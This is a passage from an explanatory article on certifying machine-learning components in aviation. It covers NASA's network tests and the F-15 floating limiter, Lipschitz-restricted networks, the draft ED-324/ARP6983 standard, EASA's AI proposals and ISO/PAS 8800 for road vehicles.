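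The pre-trained network estimated 26 numbers that describe how the undamaged aircraft responds to the air and its controls. Each depended on three to five inputs, such as speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Engineers already had values from wind tunnels and simulations, so they could compare the network's outputs with known answers. Mackall and colleagues recommended several checks:

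- Compare each output with its valid range. If an output falls outside, engineers can clip it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value.
- Record the largest error as well as the average. If 999 outputs are exactly right and one is wrong by 1, the mean squared error is only 0.001.
- Measure how quickly the output changes between neighbouring points, to find unexpected jumps. Check the whole boundary of the input range, not just its corners and midpoints.
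- Rescale inputs of very different sizes. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, a real error can round to zero and make the training look finished.
- Confirm that the weights have not changed while being loaded into a new system.

They also gave a rule that the number of training examples should be the number of weights divided by the permitted error. A network with 500 weights and a permitted error of 1% would need 50,000 examples. The rule doesn't work well for modern networks. At the same error, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, would need 13.8 billion images, about 10,000 times as many as its developers used.

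Judging by the sample data that Mackall and colleagues print, the tests could reveal a network whose output jumps or wobbles between training points, but not whether the real aircraft behaves unexpectedly there. At one speed and angle of attack, the training values for a coefficient are −0.001758 at a sideslip angle of 7.5 degrees and −0.004445 at 10 degrees. The test value at 8.75 degrees is −0.003103, almost exactly the average of the two. The other test values in that series also lie about halfway between their neighbours.

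NASA flew the network as experimental software. The engineers trained and tested it over a wider range of speeds and altitudes than they let it operate in, so in flight it stayed away from the edges of its training data.

### Limiters on a network that learns in flight

A network that learns during flight is harder to check because its weights may differ from any that engineers tested. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* how NASA flew one on a modified F-15. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, and the network learned to correct the errors that remained.

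The team had a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large enough to damage an aircraft, and the network ran on a single processor with no backup. The worst case was a "hardover", in which a faulty command moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there.

The first safeguard returned the aircraft to conventional control if a quantity such as speed, roll rate or acceleration left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll, the safeguard did not disconnect the network because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit.

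The team then built a "floating limiter", which keeps each of the network's commands within a moving window. In a simplified version, the window extends 5 units either side of its centre, and the centre moves towards the current command by at most 1 unit per second. A command that swings quickly between −4 and 4 passes through unchanged. If a command jumps from 0 to 20 and stays there, the limiter cuts it to 5 and then lets it rise by only 1 unit per second. When the limiter cuts a command, the network stops learning and a timer starts. If the command is still at the edge of the window after 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over.

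The team compared the peak vertical acceleration with and without the floating limiter in simulation:

| Simulated hardover | Without floating limiter | With floating limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch-up command | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| With a fault in the canards (small wings near the nose) | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| With the left tail surface locked | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

Without the limiter, the canard fault raised the load on the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit. The limiter kept the load well below 80% of the design limit, the maximum the team normally allowed. To look for worse cases, the team repeated each simulated manoeuvre, starting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

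The limiter sometimes disconnected the network within a few time steps or in the middle of a test manoeuvre, and pilots triggered it if they pulled back the stick too quickly.

To imitate a failure during one flight at 20,000 feet, the controller locked the left tail surface 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre. The simulator closely reproduced the aircraft's response when the team fed in the pilot's recorded movements, with the possible exception of the network's yaw command, which was very small. This match supports using the simulator to test hardovers but doesn't measure how much the network helped the pilot.

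A limiter can satisfy Kurd and Kelly's fourth criterion even if nobody understands the network. For example, the network g returns 1.5 at (0.75, 0.75) despite a limit of 1. If a simple program replaces any output above 1 with 1, the limit holds whatever the weights are, but 1 may still be the wrong answer for that input. NASA's engineers could deal with wrong commands because a conventional controller was ready to take over. Engineers have no conventional program of similar quality to take over from a network that recognises pedestrians.

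### Restricting the network so that tests cover the gaps

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski took another approach in the early 2000s. They restricted the form of the network so that engineers could use a limit on how steeply its output can change to guarantee bounds on the output between test points.

For example, f never changes by more than the total change in its two inputs. If we test it in steps of 0.01, every other input is within 0.005 of a tested value in each direction, so its output differs from a tested output by at most 0.01. If all 10,201 tests return at most 1, f never exceeds 1.01. The limit on steepness also rules out the tall spike between sums of 1.502 and 1.508 that these tests missed in the first section, because a spike that narrow could be at most 0.003 high.

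The number of tests still grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five inputs, the same spacing requires about 10.5 billion tests, and an image has far too many pixels for this approach. The restriction also rules out functions that must change abruptly. The approach is therefore better suited to a network that combines a few sensor readings than to one that interprets a camera image.

### Why aviation software rules do not fit learned components

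Most developers of civil aviation software follow the DO-178C standard. They break each requirement for the system into more detailed ones and trace these to the code. For example, a requirement to warn the crew when fuel falls below 500 kg might lead to a line of code that compares the fuel reading with 500, and to tests just above and below that value. Developers also trace the code back to the requirements, which helps them find code that has no approved purpose.

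We can trace f in this way because its second hidden unit exists to cap the output at 1. In a large trained network, one weight may affect the output in thousands of situations, and no single requirement explains its value. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that developers may struggle to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

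The program that runs the network fits the rules much better because it is ordinary code. Code coverage measures only this program, not what the network has learned. NASA's researchers divided their network's program into modules so they could test its internal workings, but Mackall and colleagues treated this as separate from checking the training.

In 2019 two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, formed a joint committee on the problem. Its first publication, a 2021 statement of concerns titled *SAE AIR6988*, examined whether existing standards for aerospace systems, software and hardware were compatible with machine learning. According to its abstract, it also outlined what a new standard would need and the next steps towards producing one.

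### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The committee has been writing that standard since then. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It sets out a development process for systems that contain machine learning and links to the existing standards for the rest of the system. If regulators accept it, developers could use it to show that they meet the law, as they already do with DO-178C.

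The work has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. EUROCAE and SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides the committee prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page later listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. In June 2027, the group plans to publish supporting information, example uses and an analysis of what the standard leaves out for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

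Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on the restricted networks described above, is the group's secretary. A network with fixed weights normally returns the same output whenever it runs the same calculation on the same input, so EUROCAE's description of AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic" is misleading for many networks. Engineers may still be unable to predict the output for inputs they have not tested, which makes it difficult to build a safety case.

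### EASA's proposals

In April 2022, EASA began with a temporary measure, *Special Condition SC-AI-01*, which added requirements for machine learning because the agency's specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. On 10 November 2025, it published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA intends the proposal, which responds to the EU's AI Act, as a framework it can later extend to more areas of aviation.

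The agency's September 2026 paper lists the questions that authorities should put to developers. The main ones cover:

| Subject | What the developer should explain |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | The system's purpose, the conditions it covers, and what people should not use it for |
| Data | How the developer selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether they represent the operating domain |
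| Performance | How well the model handles new data and disturbances, including abnormal and extreme cases |
| Human role | How alerts and overrides work, and whether the person can realistically do what the system expects of them |
| Monitoring | How the operator will notice falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and cyber threats |

EASA uses "explainability" to mean giving users, organisations and authorities the information they need about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of detail depends on the situation. A pilot might need to know that a runway detector becomes unreliable in heavy rain, while an accident investigator might need a record of what it detected. Neither necessarily needs an account of every unit in the network. Providing this information is a more modest and achievable aim than fully interpreting the network.

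The paper mentions robustness testing but does not specifically require formal verification. A proof like those about the ACAS Xu networks could still supply some of the evidence, but the questions about data, pilots and monitoring would remain.

EASA also adjusts its demands to the risk. If engineers fully and independently check everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need formal approval at all. If they rely on its output without checking, it does. The agency divides AI systems into four levels:

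- **Level 0:** collecting and analysing information with no link to decisions
- **Level 1:** helping a person to gather information or decide
- **Level 2:** acting automatically under a person's oversight
- **Level 3:** operating with little or no human intervention

The advisory networks of the 1990s would mostly belong to Level 1. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough to make them safe. People may trust a system too much or too little, and an operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations may approve the next one without checking it.

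Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. For Level 3, the agency has so far published only guidance for discussion. In a June draft, EASA (2026) considered operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August.

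Developers also continue to offer advisory systems. At a September conference, EASA showed ten AI projects chosen from 50 entries. One was a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. According to Ryan, the company says the pilot still makes the decisions.

### Road vehicles

The car industry published its guidance sooner. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024. It builds on two earlier standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing.

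Like EASA's framework, ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, the safety argument and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before agreeing on a full international standard, and it is not in itself legally binding. Aircraft makers face a stricter process because an authority must approve each design before it enters service.

### Too strict or too weak

Strict requirements can keep out systems that would make flying safer. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of seeing in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot easily provide. Rejecting a network because nobody can explain its weights could deny a pilot help finding the runway in fog. EASA accepts that some AI systems improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot, but it refuses to lower the overall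 safety standard for them.

On the other hand, the demands may be too weak by Kurd and Kelly's standard. Their first criterion requires evidence from a network's units and weights, but the questions in EASA's September paper concern data, performance and use. A developer might answer them well without being able to explain how the network reaches its outputs.

The paper also leaves the choice of method open. In it, EASA suggests asking how a developer has verified a model's robustness, but does not specify what kind of evidence is enough. One company might offer a proof that covers every small change to its test images, while another might offer test results from a few thousand images with random noise. The test results would be much weaker evidence, because random noise seldom reveals adversarial examples.
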